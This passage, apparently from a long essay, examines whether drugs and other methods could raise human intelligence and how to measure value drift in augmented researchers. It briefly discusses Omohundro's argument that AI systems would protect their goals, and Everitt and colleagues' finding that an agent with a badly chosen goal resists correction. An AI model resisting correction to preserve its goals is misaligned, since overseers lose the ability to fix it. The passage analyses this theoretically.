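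It is still reasonable to hope that drugs could produce small gains in many people. Bostrom imagined a drug that made 10 million scientists 1 percent better at their work, and an average effect of 0.12 or 0.21 might produce a gain that large if it lasted and carried over from tests to science. The knapsack and exam trials showed no sign that it carries over, though neither was large enough to detect a 1 percent gain.

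### Why a better score may not mean more intelligence

A test score depends partly on general intelligence and partly on abilities that matter only for that kind of test. A drug that raised general intelligence should therefore raise scores on nearly every test, with the largest gains on the tests that depend most on general intelligence. If a drug only helped people stay alert, scores should go up mainly on long, dull tests.

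Methylphenidate's results look more like the second case. Its effect was above 0.4 on recall and sustained attention, but close to zero on updating working memory, switching between tasks and selective attention. Ilieva, Hook and Farah suggest that healthy people may take stimulants more for energy and motivation than for better thinking. A person who tries harder on a tedious test will score higher without becoming more intelligent.

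Modafinil looks a little more promising, since its clearest effect was on updating working memory, an ability closely related to reasoning. But that result came from five trials, and it did not always hold when Roberts and colleagues repeated the analysis leaving out one trial at a time.

The most direct evidence comes from abstract puzzles like Raven's matrices, which depend on general intelligence more than most tests do. Amphetamine did not change scores on these puzzles in the trial of 46 people, and creatine's effect was too small to distinguish from chance. On a similar test used by Repantis and colleagues, the men on methylphenidate got 74 percent of the puzzles they attempted right, compared with 68 percent on placebo, but a gap of that size is common by chance among 16 people. Modafinil and caffeine made no significant difference either.

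Bowman and colleagues also gave their participants four standard tests, which measured reaction time, planning, working memory and self-control. A drug's effect on someone's scores on those tests did not predict its effect on their performance on the knapsack problems, which is another reason not to read too much into standard tests. Researchers have rarely measured how drugs affect performance on hard problems, which is what matters to someone who has to solve them.

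### From 2 points to 105

Even if these gains were entirely in general intelligence, they would be tiny compared with what advocates want. On the IQ scale, modafinil's average effect of 0.12 converts to 1.8 points (0.12 × 15), and methylphenidate's 0.21 to about 3.2. Benson-Tilsen's target of 205 is 105 points above average, and modafinil would provide less than 2 percent of that. For a researcher who already had an IQ of 160, it would provide 4 percent of the remaining 45 points.

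This conversion could underestimate the gain in general intelligence, because each test reflects general intelligence only in part, so a rise in it would produce a smaller rise in test scores. If a typical test in these trials has a correlation of 0.5 with general intelligence (an assumed figure), and if modafinil's whole effect comes from a rise in general intelligence, that rise would be 0.12 / 0.5 = 0.24 standard deviations, or 3.6 points. The same calculation gives methylphenidate about 6 points, though the uneven pattern of its effects makes this unlikely. A 6-point gain would still leave about 99 points to find.

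The trials are too small to settle whether a drug adds one IQ point or none, but strong augmentation means a gain of at least 30 points, or two standard deviations, which would be obvious even in a trial of 46 people. The volunteers who took amphetamine solved an average of 8.2 of 12 matrices on placebo, with a standard deviation of about 2, and 8.1 on the drug. A gain of two standard deviations would have had the average person solving all 12.

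### Taking several drugs at once

People who use nootropics often combine them in "stacks", hoping that small gains will add up. Adding modafinil's 0.12, methylphenidate's 0.21 and creatine's 0.09 gives 0.42 standard deviations, or a little over 6 IQ points. This total is valid only if each drug works as well in combination as it does alone, and if gains on different tests are gains in the same ability.

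There is little reason to expect the benefits of different stimulants to add up when they are taken together. Modafinil, methylphenidate and amphetamine all raise levels of dopamine, a neurotransmitter involved in attention and motivation. Many researchers think that both too much and too little dopamine impair thinking, so a second stimulant might cancel the benefit of the first. In the knapsack experiment, individual responses to modafinil and d-amphetamine were strongly correlated (0.70), as one would expect if the two drugs had similar effects. Caffeine and creatine work in different ways, so their effects are more likely to add to a stimulant's.

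The trials described here do not show whether the drugs' benefits add up when taken together, because they tested each drug by itself. Repantis and colleagues gave each man only one of their three drugs, and Bowman and colleagues kept the sessions at least a week apart. A proper test of two drugs needs four groups: one taking both, one taking only the first, one taking only the second and one taking neither. If each drug's effect were about 0.12, such a trial would need roughly 8,700 people, compared with 123 in the largest creatine trial, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a loss of that size when the drugs are combined.

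## Why simple changes rarely make a brain smarter

Drug trials in healthy people have found small gains at best, and an argument from the 1990s gives a reason to expect this. If a small chemical change could make people much smarter without any drawbacks, natural selection would probably have made that change already.

Yudkowsky (1996) wrote in *Sites*, a message he posted to an online mailing list that November, "Any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage." He called this Algernon's law, after the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically raised intelligence does not last. By May 1997 people on the list were quoting a version that covered only "simple major enhancements". The original wording implies that even the small benefit of a cup of coffee has a hidden disadvantage, while adding "major" allows for small gains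 without one.

### Why evolution would have got there first

The argument assumes that a mutation can make any simple change to the brain. For example, a mutation can raise the level of a neurotransmitter by weakening the enzyme that breaks it down. In *Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996) added that the human brain grew quickly and recently, so its parts have had little time to become so interdependent that further improvement is difficult. He thought all the major natural mutations had probably occurred by now. If one of them had greatly raised intelligence without doing harm, its carriers would have had more children and everyone would now have it.

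This argument assumes that greater intelligence helped people to reproduce. Some critics doubt it, because hunting requires only limited intelligence. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who has tested many nootropics on himself, answers that intelligence also helps people plan, navigate and outwit rivals. The question is hard to settle because nobody can measure how many children the most intelligent Stone Age people had.

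Natural selection also takes time. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 percent takes 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01 percent of a population to half of it, according to *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021). At 25 years a generation, that is 230,000 years. The time is inversely proportional to the benefit, so a mutation that raises fitness by 1 percent would take only 23,000 years. The law is therefore more convincing for changes with large benefits than for those with small benefits, which may still be spreading.

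### Three kinds of exception

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turned the law into a question about any proposed enhancement: why have people not already evolved to be that way? They found three kinds of answer that do not require human engineers to be better than evolution.

Scarce food and dangerous births may limit the brain less now than when humans evolved, as Bostrom and Ord said. The brain is about 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy, and in newborns it uses 60 percent. Most people in rich countries would accept burning a few more calories to think better, and surgeons can now deliver a baby with a larger head by caesarean section.

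People may also want something that does not help them reproduce, such as contraception. In *Nootropics and Algernon's Law* (1997), Yudkowsky accepted that a drug might make people smarter but less interested in having children. But he wanted proof that the two effects were inseparable, because otherwise evolution could have produced the greater intelligence alone.

Finally, evolution may have been unable to produce a better design. No animal could grow a silicon chip, and some improvements need several changes at once, each harmful by itself. The human appendix may be an example. People might be better off without one, and a surgeon can remove it. But evolution could not get rid of it by shrinking it gradually, because a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected.

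Gwern developed the argument further in *The Algernon Argument* (2010) and uses it to judge supplements. He distrusts any claim that a simple change brings a large benefit with no side effects. He does take vitamin D and melatonin, because his ancestors did not spend their days indoors and their evenings under electric light.

### Which drugs could be exceptions

Although no animal makes donepezil, evolution could have produced much the same effect through a mutation that weakened the enzyme that breaks down acetylcholine. The same is true of methylphenidate and amphetamine, since mutations can also change how much dopamine a brain releases and how quickly the dopamine is cleared away. Critics reply that a mutation can be harmful by itself but useful in combination with others, but a pill that imitated only that one mutation would probably be harmful by itself too.

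A better objection is that a mutation acts for life, starting in the womb, while a pill wears off. Intense concentration might be useful on the day of an exam even if it would be terrible to live with permanently.

If sleep only saved energy, using caffeine or modafinil to sleep less would be worthwhile now that food is cheap. Gwern defends modafinil partly on these grounds, because it seems to make people burn more calories. Bostrom and Sandberg are more cautious, because sleep has other functions that researchers do not understand well, and losing those could matter more than the extra calories.

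Creatine is perhaps the best candidate for the exception about changed conditions, because ancestors who were short of food may not have been able to spare the materials to make more of it. The racetams could also qualify, because *What is Algernon's Law?*, a critique of the law, suggests that they use up choline, a nutrient anyone can now buy. But meeting the exception only removes a reason to expect a drug to fail. Creatine still did little or nothing in the trials, and hardly anyone has tested racetams in healthy adults.

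### Focus at the expense of flexibility

Methylphenidate and amphetamine may also suit modern life because they help people sustain focused effort, at the expense of more relaxed, wandering thought. Bostrom and colleagues write that people in the ancestral environment had to stay aware of their surroundings in case of predators or enemies, and did not have to look at a spreadsheet for hours.

An office worker might welcome that trade-off, but getting better at one kind of thinking and worse at another is not a gain in general intelligence. The less systematic searching in the knapsack experiment may have been part of the decline.

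Yudkowsky used a simple model to show why such trades can lose more than they gain. Suppose an ability works by searching a tree of possibilities that branches in two at each step, and needs one neuron for each possibility at the last step. Searching ten steps ahead takes about 1,000 neurons (2^10 = 1,024). If the ability takes over all 1,000 neurons of a neighbouring ability, it can search 11 steps ahead, a gain of 10 percent, but the neighbouring ability is lost. Real brains are not built like this, but many hard problems do branch this way, so doubling the resources devoted to them often brings only a small improvement.

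He also warned against removing unpleasant feelings that are useful. His example was the Sphex wasp, which drags a paralysed cricket to the entrance of its burrow, then inspects the inside before taking the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp drags it back and inspects the burrow again. One wasp did this forty times. A person would get frustrated and try something else. A drug that removed frustration might therefore leave a researcher working contentedly on an approach that could not succeed.

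### Why the same dose helps one person and harms another

If a better memory were simply an advantage, brains should already have evolved the small molecular changes that improve it. In *Why Aren't We Smarter Already*, Hills and Hertwig ask why brains have not evolved, for example, extra NMDA receptors (proteins involved in learning) in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that forms memories. They answer that the mind is a balance between competing needs. As evidence, they cite side effects and the inverted U, a pattern in which performance rises with a drug's dose up to some point and then falls.

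Dopamine's effect on working memory is the standard example. People have trouble holding information in mind when they have too little dopamine or too much, so the effect of a dose depends on the person's starting level.

The table shows this with invented numbers. Suppose a person's memory score is 100 − (*d* − 10)², where *d* is her dopamine level. The score is highest when *d* is 10. Each person takes a dose that raises *d* by 4.

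| Person | Dopamine before and after | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well below the best level | 6 → 10 | 84 | 100 | +16 |
| Slightly below it | 8 → 12 | 96 | 96 | 0 |
| At the best level | 10 → 14 | 100 | 84 | −16 |

The average effect in a trial of these three people would be zero, although the drug greatly helped one and harmed another. Half the dose would change their scores by +12, +4 and −4, for an average gain of 4. So a small average effect in a real trial could hide larger gains and losses, and choosing a better dose for each person could improve the average.

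But no dose takes anyone above 100, because the drug moves people along the curve without raising its peak. Making the best researchers better requires raising the peak, and if they are already close to it, a stimulant is more likely to harm them than to help. The amphetamine trial fits this picture on only three of its 13 tests, where low scorers improved and high scorers got slightly worse. A low score also isn't a reliable sign of low dopamine, since people do badly on memory tests for many other reasons.

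### Repairing a deficit

One objection to the law is that some simple changes have clearly worked. *The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement research is weak* (JanBrauner, 2019) gives iodine supplements and coffee as examples. Coffee mainly helps tired people, but iodine is a strong case. The thyroid gland uses iodine to make a hormone that a fetus's brain needs to develop properly, and in many places the soil and food contain too little. Adding a trace of it to salt solves the problem. Gwern estimates that correcting iodine and iron deficiencies has raised IQ by about 10 points on average, far more than any drug has in healthy people.

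*What is Algernon's Law?* reasonably counts iodised salt among the things that human technology can do and evolution could not, but iodine helps by letting a brain develop normally. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that repair is easier than enhancement, because a mechanic who finds the broken part of a machine can fix it without knowing how to design a better machine. Once a person has enough iodine, more does not make her smarter, and a large excess can disrupt the thyroid.

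Lead lowers intelligence by poisoning the developing brain. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled data on 1,333 children and found that those with 30 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood scored about 7 IQ points lower than otherwise similar children with 2.4. Children with 10 micrograms already showed more than half of that loss. Removing lead from paint, petrol and water protects future children from this loss, but does not make anyone smarter than a child who was never exposed. Likewise, a good night's sleep only restores a tired person to their usual level.

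Repairing a deficiency can still produce many more very able people. If a deficiency lowered everyone's IQ by 10 points in a country of 100 million people, bringing the average from 100 to 90, about 150 of them would have IQs above 160, assuming a normal distribution. If they had all grown up without the deficiency, about 3,200 would. Even then, the expected number above 205, Benson-Tilsen's target, would be about 0.0001, so almost certainly nobody would reach it.

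It is also unclear how many large deficits remain to be found. Gwern argues that nutritionists have looked for missing nutrients by running huge surveys and raising animals on artificial diets, and have found nothing comparable since iodine and iron. But many people still lack iodine or are exposed to lead, and fixing these known problems could raise more people's IQs than a new pill would.

### Why small gains may be no easier to find

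Algernon's law, in its later wording, allows small gains with no downside, but Benson-Tilsen argues against looking for those first. He counts any gain under 15 IQ points as weak. He grants that a weak method must be at least as easy to find as a strong one, since a strong method would also provide a small gain, but he thinks this advantage is mostly illusory.

His main reason is that good evidence for a weak method usually points to a strong one. For example, evidence that choosing among embryos gives a small gain is also evidence that larger genetic changes would give a large one. Stimulants can't be scaled up this way, because beyond a certain dose they make people perform worse.

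Small gains are also harder to detect. A trial would need about 3,100 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 1.5 IQ points, but only about a dozen to have the same chance of detecting a gain of 30. Practice also raises IQ scores, so someone who tests himself every week while trying supplements will probably score higher whatever he takes. Even a real small gain makes little difference to the world unless millions of people bother to pursue it. Benson-Tilsen notes that a quarter or more of American adults sleep badly, even though going to bed earlier is free.

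The argument is partly circular, since it tends to count a well-supported weak method as an early version of a strong one. Benson-Tilsen admits that his idea of a weak method is muddled. He also thinks he could be wrong about whether the effects of several treatments add up. They might if the treatments work in different ways and general intelligence depends on many parts of the brain that each need only a slight adjustment. He would like to see a determined, well-documented search for such treatments.

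### What the law leaves open

The Association for Psychological Science's press release *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?*, about a paper by Hills and Hertwig, says there are limits on how smart humans can get. It compares intelligence to height, saying that being eight feet tall might be nice but most hearts could not pump blood that high. Algernon's law does not establish such a limit. The comparison shows only that changing one part of a body can overload another, and someone who could also strengthen the heart could increase height further.

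Yudkowsky thought engineers could achieve this kind of redesign by combining changes that would each be harmful alone but would compensate for one another. Evolution might take eons to assemble such a combination. He meant the law as a warning to people who expected to become geniuses by running a current through the frontal cortex, and he wrote that it "isn't absolute".

Trial and error is unlikely to find such a combination. One of Gwern's critics pointed out that 100 nootropics can be combined in about 10^30 ways, and that one of them might double a person's IQ. If everyone alive tried a new mixture every day, testing them all would take about 400 quadrillion years. Gwern replied that such a mixture, even if it exists, is useless if nobody can find it.

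People with very high IQs provide better evidence that large gains are possible. A healthy person with an IQ of 160 shows that a human brain can work at that level without ruinous side effects. Her advantage comes partly from many genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. Natural selection acts very slowly on such variants, which helps explain why they have not spread to everyone. Benson-Tilsen expects that changing many of them would keep raising intelligence beyond the point where stimulants stop helping, because the genome influences many parts of the brain's development.

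## What keeping the same goals would mean and how to measure it

A method that added 50 IQ points would be no use to the proposal if its users stopped wanting what they had wanted before. Checking for this is hard because a person's goals aren't held in a separate part of the brain, as they could be in an AI. A programmer could put an AI's goal in one file and its planning software in another, then improve the planner without changing the goal.

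*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) reviews evidence that several brain systems each assign a value to the same option. One system favors actions that brought a reward before, while another predicts an action's results and estimates how good they would be. The two can favor different actions, as when someone who has decided to quit smoking lights a cigarette. Stimulants raise dopamine, which helps adjust both systems as a person learns. A drug meant to improve attention might therefore also change what a person finds worth doing.

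Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that the system that pictures results may contain a fairly consistent set of preferences, which habits obscure. If so, strengthening that system alone would bring people's actions closer to what they would choose on reflection. But nobody has yet read such preferences from a brain, so nobody could check whether a treatment had changed them.

### Four changes that can look alike

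Suppose a researcher works on AI safety because she wants people to survive. After a year on a new drug, she starts to behave differently. Any of four changes could explain it.

| What changed | Example | Value drift? |
|---|---|---|
| Her means | She gives up experiments for mathematical theory, which she thinks will protect people better | No |
| Her beliefs | She decides that AI is not dangerous and takes a job making it more capable | No |
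| How strongly she wants things | She still wants people to survive, but now wants fame more | Yes, if it lasts and she would not have endorsed it |
| Her final ends | She wants the most intelligent beings possible to exist, even if they replace people | Yes, unless she would have endorsed it |

The whole purpose of augmentation is to give people better means of achieving their goals. New beliefs can change behavior as drastically as new goals can. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two factions, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer, so good accident statistics could turn a Dexter into a Sinister without changing what he ultimately wants.

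A drug could also change the researcher's beliefs without giving her new evidence, for example by making her overconfident. She could then build a machine that kills people while still wanting them to survive. Her values would not have changed, but a safety trial should look for unfounded changes in belief too.

The strength of people's wants varies during the day. A hungry researcher, for example, may care more about eating than about helping humanity. A lasting change in the strength of wants is more serious, and it may be a more likely danger than a wholly new goal. Most people already want some fame and power, so a drug would only have to strengthen those wants.

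The boundaries between these changes are disputed, partly because people cannot always tell their means from their ends. A man who has spent thirty years earning money to feel secure may come to want money for its own sake. People also have desires about their desires. Muehlhauser and Helm describe a sociopath who reads about altruism and wishes he wanted to help others. A treatment that granted his wish would change his goals, but it would not count as value drift, because he would have endorsed the change beforehand.

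Relying on the earlier person's endorsement also has problems. The LessWrong user erratio compared Gandhi refusing a pill that would make murder seem acceptable with a depressed person refusing a cure. Both want to stay as they are, but many people would respect only Gandhi's refusal. The earlier person may also lack relevant facts. A reader commenting on *Mahatma Armstrong CEVed to death*, which discusses a person who changes in many stages, suggested giving the first and last versions of the person all the facts that each considers relevant, then seeing whether they agree. The reader accepted that a racist first version might still reject a tolerant last version.

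### Intelligence does not fix what a mind wants

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis because it treats intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes. By intelligence he meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, which someone could use to cure malaria or to count the grains of sand on a beach.

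One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is morally right and then want to do it. The philosopher David Hume's view that belief cannot move anyone to act without some desire would answer this objection, but Bostrom's argument does not depend on it. Even if moral truths motivate everyone who fully understands them, a mind could be superb at planning and lack whatever ability it takes to understand them.

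He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain except on Tuesdays. When planning ahead, this man prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at arranging his appointments so that any pain falls on a Tuesday.

The thesis is about which minds are possible, so it does not predict how a particular person would change if she became smarter. Greater intelligence need not make her kinder or less kind. The thesis also cannot show whether intelligent people tend to want different things from other people, though surveys can.

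Bostrom allowed some exceptions. A very unintelligent mind might be unable to hold a complicated goal, so augmentation could give people goals they couldn't have held before. He also thought a computer copy of a human brain might inherit the person's motives, but warned that copying or later enhancement could easily corrupt them.

### Why Gandhi refuses the pill

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, clarify their goals and protect those goals. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, he gave the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist gave it the goal of burning books, it would work against what it had originally wanted, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

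*Preference stability*, a page on LessWrong, describes an argument about Gandhi that writers on AI risk often make. Someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he expects that he would then kill people, which he now thinks would be bad. The argument works only if Gandhi knows what the pill does.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows mathematically how much depends on this knowledge. Its agents choose actions by adding up the utility (a number for how good things are) they expect at each future step, giving later steps less weight. The paper compares three ways a self-modifying agent might calculate this sum.

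To see the difference, suppose taking the pill would earn Gandhi enough money to save 200 lives, but he would then kill 1,000 people (both figures are invented).

| Type of agent | How Gandhi expects to behave | Goals he judges by | Value of taking the pill | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | As he does now | His present ones | +200 | Takes it |
| Hedonistic | As a killer | Those he will have later | +800 | Takes it |
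| Realistic | As a killer | His present ones | −800 | Refuses |

The hedonistic Gandhi gets +800 because he judges by his future self's tastes, which would count 1,000 killings as a gain and 200 saved lives as a loss. Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent will make only harmless changes to itself. An ignorant agent may damage its goals by accident, and a hedonistic agent has a reason to replace its goals with ones that are easier to satisfy.

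A volunteer who takes a new drug is like the ignorant Gandhi unless someone has already measured how the drug affects people's goals. The trials of stimulants in healthy people mainly measured memory, attention and reasoning, so they provide little evidence about changes in goals. Someone who takes a drug because it will make her content with whatever she does is closer to the hedonistic Gandhi.

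People sometimes make choices that they know will change their goals. Bostrom points out that a person who does not much like children may decide to have one, knowing that she will come to love the child for its own sake. She may want to become someone who loves a child, or want a life that includes that love. People might also choose to develop a real dislike of breaking promises so that others will trust them.

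Perfectly defending one's goals isn't always desirable, either. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent with a badly chosen goal will resist anyone who tries to correct it. A cruel man who knew that a drug would make him kind could refuse it for the same reason as Gandhi.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent can be rational about means without keeping its goals. Giving up a goal makes an agent worse at achieving it, but by then the agent no longer has that goal, so it is not failing to pursue anything it wants. A defender of Omohundro can correctly reply that Gandhi still wants people to live when he decides about the pill, which gives him a reason to refuse. But the paper's argument still raises a problem for augmentation. A researcher whose goals have changed may find nothing wrong with her reasoning, because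 her new plans serve her new goals. Other people would have to notice the change, or she would have to check her goals against a record of what she used to want.

### A long way in small steps

Gandhi may also accept a series of changes that he would have refused all at once. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, someone offers him $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1 percent less reluctant to murder. He accepts because he would still be very peaceful and could give the money to charity. He might sensibly decide to take five pills and then stop.

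However, the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill is already 5 percent less reluctant than the original Gandhi. He does not mind going 5 percent further, and neither does the Gandhi who results from that. If each pill removes 1 percent of the remaining reluctance, 69 pills remove half of the original amount and 230 remove nine tenths, although no version of Gandhi wanted more than a slight change.

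The essay recommends setting a limit in advance and attaching a penalty to crossing it. For example, Gandhi could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if Gandhi takes a sixth pill.

Raising intelligence slowly, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, protects against small changes adding up only if supervisors compare the person with how she was before the first treatment. Suppose each of ten treatments lowers her altruism by 0.15 standard deviations, and her supervisors allow any change smaller than 0.2. If they compare her only with her last assessment, she passes every time but ends up 1.5 standard deviations below where she started. If the changes were randomly up or down, they would partly cancel, and the typical total change would be about 0.47 standard deviations (0.15 × √10).

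If observers take the same treatment, their goals could change in the same way as those of the person they are observing. It would be safer for her to write down, before the first dose, how much her goals may change, and for people who are not taking the drug to have the power to stop the treatment.

### When a goal stops making sense

A smarter person may also discover that the world does not contain the thing she wanted. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is a model of what exists. Its example is an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither basic nor clearly defined, it no longer knows what its goal refers to.

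De Blanc tried to translate an agent's goals from its old model of the world to a new one. In a simple test, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. His program searched for a way to match the two sets of squares so that the models' predictions of what the agent would see and how it would move agreed as closely as possible. It matched the old right-hand end with the new one, so the agent kept its goal.

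The match was less clear for the squares between the ends. The program matched the middle square of the new corridor to the second and third squares of the old one, with a probability of about one half each. An agent that had wanted to stand on the second square would therefore value the new middle square about half as much. De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it would take too much computing for large models.

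He noted that humans go through such crises too. Someone who has devoted her life to saving souls might stop believing in souls. She could decide that she had cared about people's minds all along, or that her work had been pointless, and her old goal doesn't determine which answer is right.

The AI safety researcher could face a similar problem. She wants people to survive, but becoming smarter might change her view of what a person is. If she concluded that a computer copy of someone is the same person, she might accept a future that her earlier self would have called extinction. Her beliefs would have changed for good reasons, but the effect on everyone else could be as large as if her goals had changed.

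### Losing touch with what one values

The philosopher Nicholas Agar opposes what he calls radical enhancement, which would raise abilities far beyond what humans can now do, but he accepts smaller improvements. In *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he argues that radical enhancement would cut people off from much of what they value, because those things depend on human abilities and human company.

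For example, a woman might love playing chess with her brother. After a radical enhancement, his play could seem as simple to her as noughts and crosses. She would be right that the games were now too easy for her, but she would have lost something she treasured. Even if she were happy afterwards, that would not show that she had been wrong to treasure it.

This objection applies best to adults. A child whose parents edited her genes before birth has no earlier attachments to lose, although she might still find it hard to care about what her friends care about. She also had no goals before the editing, so value drift as defined here cannot occur at the moment of treatment. Her goals could still differ from those she would have had without the editing.

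L. A. Paul, another philosopher, doubts that people can decide rationally about such changes by imagining the results. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she discusses choices that teach people something they could not have known beforehand and change what they care about. Her main real example is becoming a parent, and her most famous imaginary one is becoming a vampire. In the vampire case, all your friends who have become vampires say they love it, but they are judging by vampire preferences. You do not know what being a vampire is like, and even if you did, you would have to decide whether your present or future preferences should count.

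Paul suggests that people can still choose rationally by asking whether they want to discover who they would become. A person may reasonably decide this way about her own life, but it is a poor basis for choosing who will build a superintelligence, since everyone else has to live with the result. Good trials could show the public how augmented people usually change, which would solve part of Paul's problem, but they could not settle whose preferences ought to count.

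The usual reply to Agar and Paul is Bostrom and Ord's comparison with growing up. Children lose interest in toys they adored and acquire goals they once found absurd, and people welcome the change. Yudkowsky said that as people grow up and choose between moralities, they come to prefer views that are consistent, unbiased and factually correct. Augmented people might go further in the same direction.

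The reply shows that a change in goals is not always a loss, but it is less convincing as a reason to trust the result. Children grow towards values that the adults around them already hold, so those adults can usually tell whether a teenager is maturing or going wrong. Nobody has seen a person's IQ rise from 160 to 205, so observers would have nothing to compare the change with.

### A trial that measures gain and drift together

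Researchers could randomly assign healthy adults to take a drug or a placebo for several months. They would measure each volunteer's intelligence and goals before the treatment, near the end of it, and some weeks after it stopped. Each volunteer would stay in one group, because in a crossover trial a lasting change in goals could carry over from the drug period into the placebo period and make the two look alike.

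To measure intelligence, they would use many different kinds of tests, with a new version of each one every time.

Researchers could measure values with a questionnaire such as psychologist Shalom Schwartz's, which covers ten basic values, including power, achievement and concern for people close to oneself. But people do not know their own preferences very well. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which men looked at photographs of two women and chose the one they found more attractive. The experimenters sometimes used sleight of hand to give a man the other photograph. Very few of the men noticed, and the rest explained why they had preferred the face they had just rejected.

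Economic games played for real money measure what people do, not only what they say. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to share with a stranger, who must accept the decision. In the ultimatum game, the stranger can reject the offer, and then neither player gets anything. A volunteer who starts offering more in the ultimatum game may have become more generous or just better at predicting rejections. Researchers could distinguish the two by asking what she expects the stranger to do and by comparing her choices in both games.

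Friends and relatives could report changes that a volunteer does not notice in herself. They should fill in the same questionnaire before and during the treatment, without knowing whether she is taking the drug. Specific questions, such as whether she has broken a promise in the past month, are better than a general question about whether she seems different.

The tests after withdrawal would show whether any change lasts. Researchers should wait until withdrawal symptoms have passed before running them, because a tired or irritable volunteer may be less generous for a few days. They should also ask her whether she still agrees with important decisions she made on the drug. Even a temporary change could do permanent damage if it led her to make an irreversible decision.

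Finally, each volunteer should write down before the first dose which changes she would welcome. Otherwise, the trial could show that her goals had changed but not whether the change was value drift.

### How many people it would take

For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

*n* = 2(*a* + *b*)² / *d*²

where *d* is the effect to detect, in standard deviations. The number *a* sets the risk of a false alarm, and *b* sets the chance of detecting a real effect. The usual choices are 1.96, for a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and 0.84, for an 80 percent chance of detection. An effect of 0.2 then requires 2 × 2.8² / 0.2², or about 390 people per group. Modafinil's average effect of 0.12 requires about 1,090.

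Showing that a value has barely moved requires an equivalence test. Researchers first choose the largest change they would tolerate, then try to rule out both a rise and a fall of that size. With a limit of 0.2 and no true change, *a* is 1.645 and *b* is 1.28, which gives about 430 people per group.

| What the trial should show | People per group |
|---|---|
| A gain of 2 standard deviations (30 IQ points) | 6 |
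| A gain of 0.2 | 390 |
| A gain of 0.12 | 1,090 |
| One value moved by less than 0.2, if it did not move at all | 430 |
| One value moved by less than 0.2, if it really moved by 0.1 | 1,240 |
| One value moved by less than 0.1, if it did not move at all | 1,710 |
| Ten unrelated values each moved by less than 0.2, if none moved | 770 |

All these figures assume an 80 percent chance of success. The row for ten values needs more people because the trial has to succeed on every value. With 430 people per group, it would do so only about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰) if the values were independent. Real values are related, so the trial would need somewhat fewer people than that row lists.

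Testing volunteers before treatment reduces the number the trial needs. If scores before and after treatment have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier score cuts that number by about half. The trial then needs some extra volunteers to allow for dropouts.

If a method greatly raised intelligence, a study could show this with very few people, but it would take hundreds to show that even one value stayed nearly the same. The method's supporters would therefore know that it worked long before they knew whether it had changed people's goals.

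### Why finding no change is not enough

Small trials can miss changes in values just as they miss small gains in ability. If a trial with 20 people per group found no difference at all in a value, the true shift could still be as large as about 0.6 standard deviations in either direction. A report from a trial that size that a drug had "no significant effect" on altruism would be very weak evidence that the drug was safe.

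Passing an equivalence test is much better evidence, but a limit of 0.2 standard deviations may not be strict enough. If altruism is normally distributed, about 1 person in 740 is more than three standard deviations below average. If everyone's altruism fell by 0.2 standard deviations, about 1 in 390 would be below that same level. Imprecise questionnaires and games also make changes look smaller. If half the variation in a game's results is random error, a true shift of 0.28 appears as 0.2.

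An average can also hide individual changes. If a drug made half the volunteers more altruistic and half less so by the same amount, the average would not change. Researchers could check whether scores had become more spread out. Rare changes would be harder to find. Suppose 1 percent of people on a drug became ruthless, each falling by two standard deviations in altruism. A group of 430 would probably contain about four of them, but the average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations.

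Even if the researchers checked all 430 volunteers and found that none had become ruthless, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.7 percent. At that rate, a team of 100 augmented researchers would have about an even chance of including someone who had.

The treatment could also make the tests less reliable. Smarter volunteers may be better at guessing which answers the researchers hope to see, so their questionnaire answers could stay the same even if their values changed. Games with real money are harder to fake because being kind costs the player money, but a patient person might give it up to gain people's trust. Nobody knows how well sharing $10 with a stranger predicts what someone would do with control of a superintelligence.

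## How drugs that act on cognition change motives and moral choices

The stimulants that people take to think better raise dopamine and noradrenaline, neurotransmitters that the brain also uses to decide what is worth doing. Researchers have given these drugs, and others that act on serotonin, to healthy people and measured how hard they chose to work, how they shared money, what risks they took and how much money they would accept to hurt a stranger. Most of these experiments tested a single dose, and few measured both thinking and motives.

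### The same chemicals for thinking and wanting

Dopamine affects thinking in at least two parts of the brain. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, holds the rules and facts a task requires, and dopamine helps keep them stable. The striatum, deeper in the brain, helps control which new information enters working memory. Westbrook, Frank and Cools explain in *A mosaic of cost–benefit control over cortico-striatal circuitry* that the striatum also helps choose a person's actions in a similar way.

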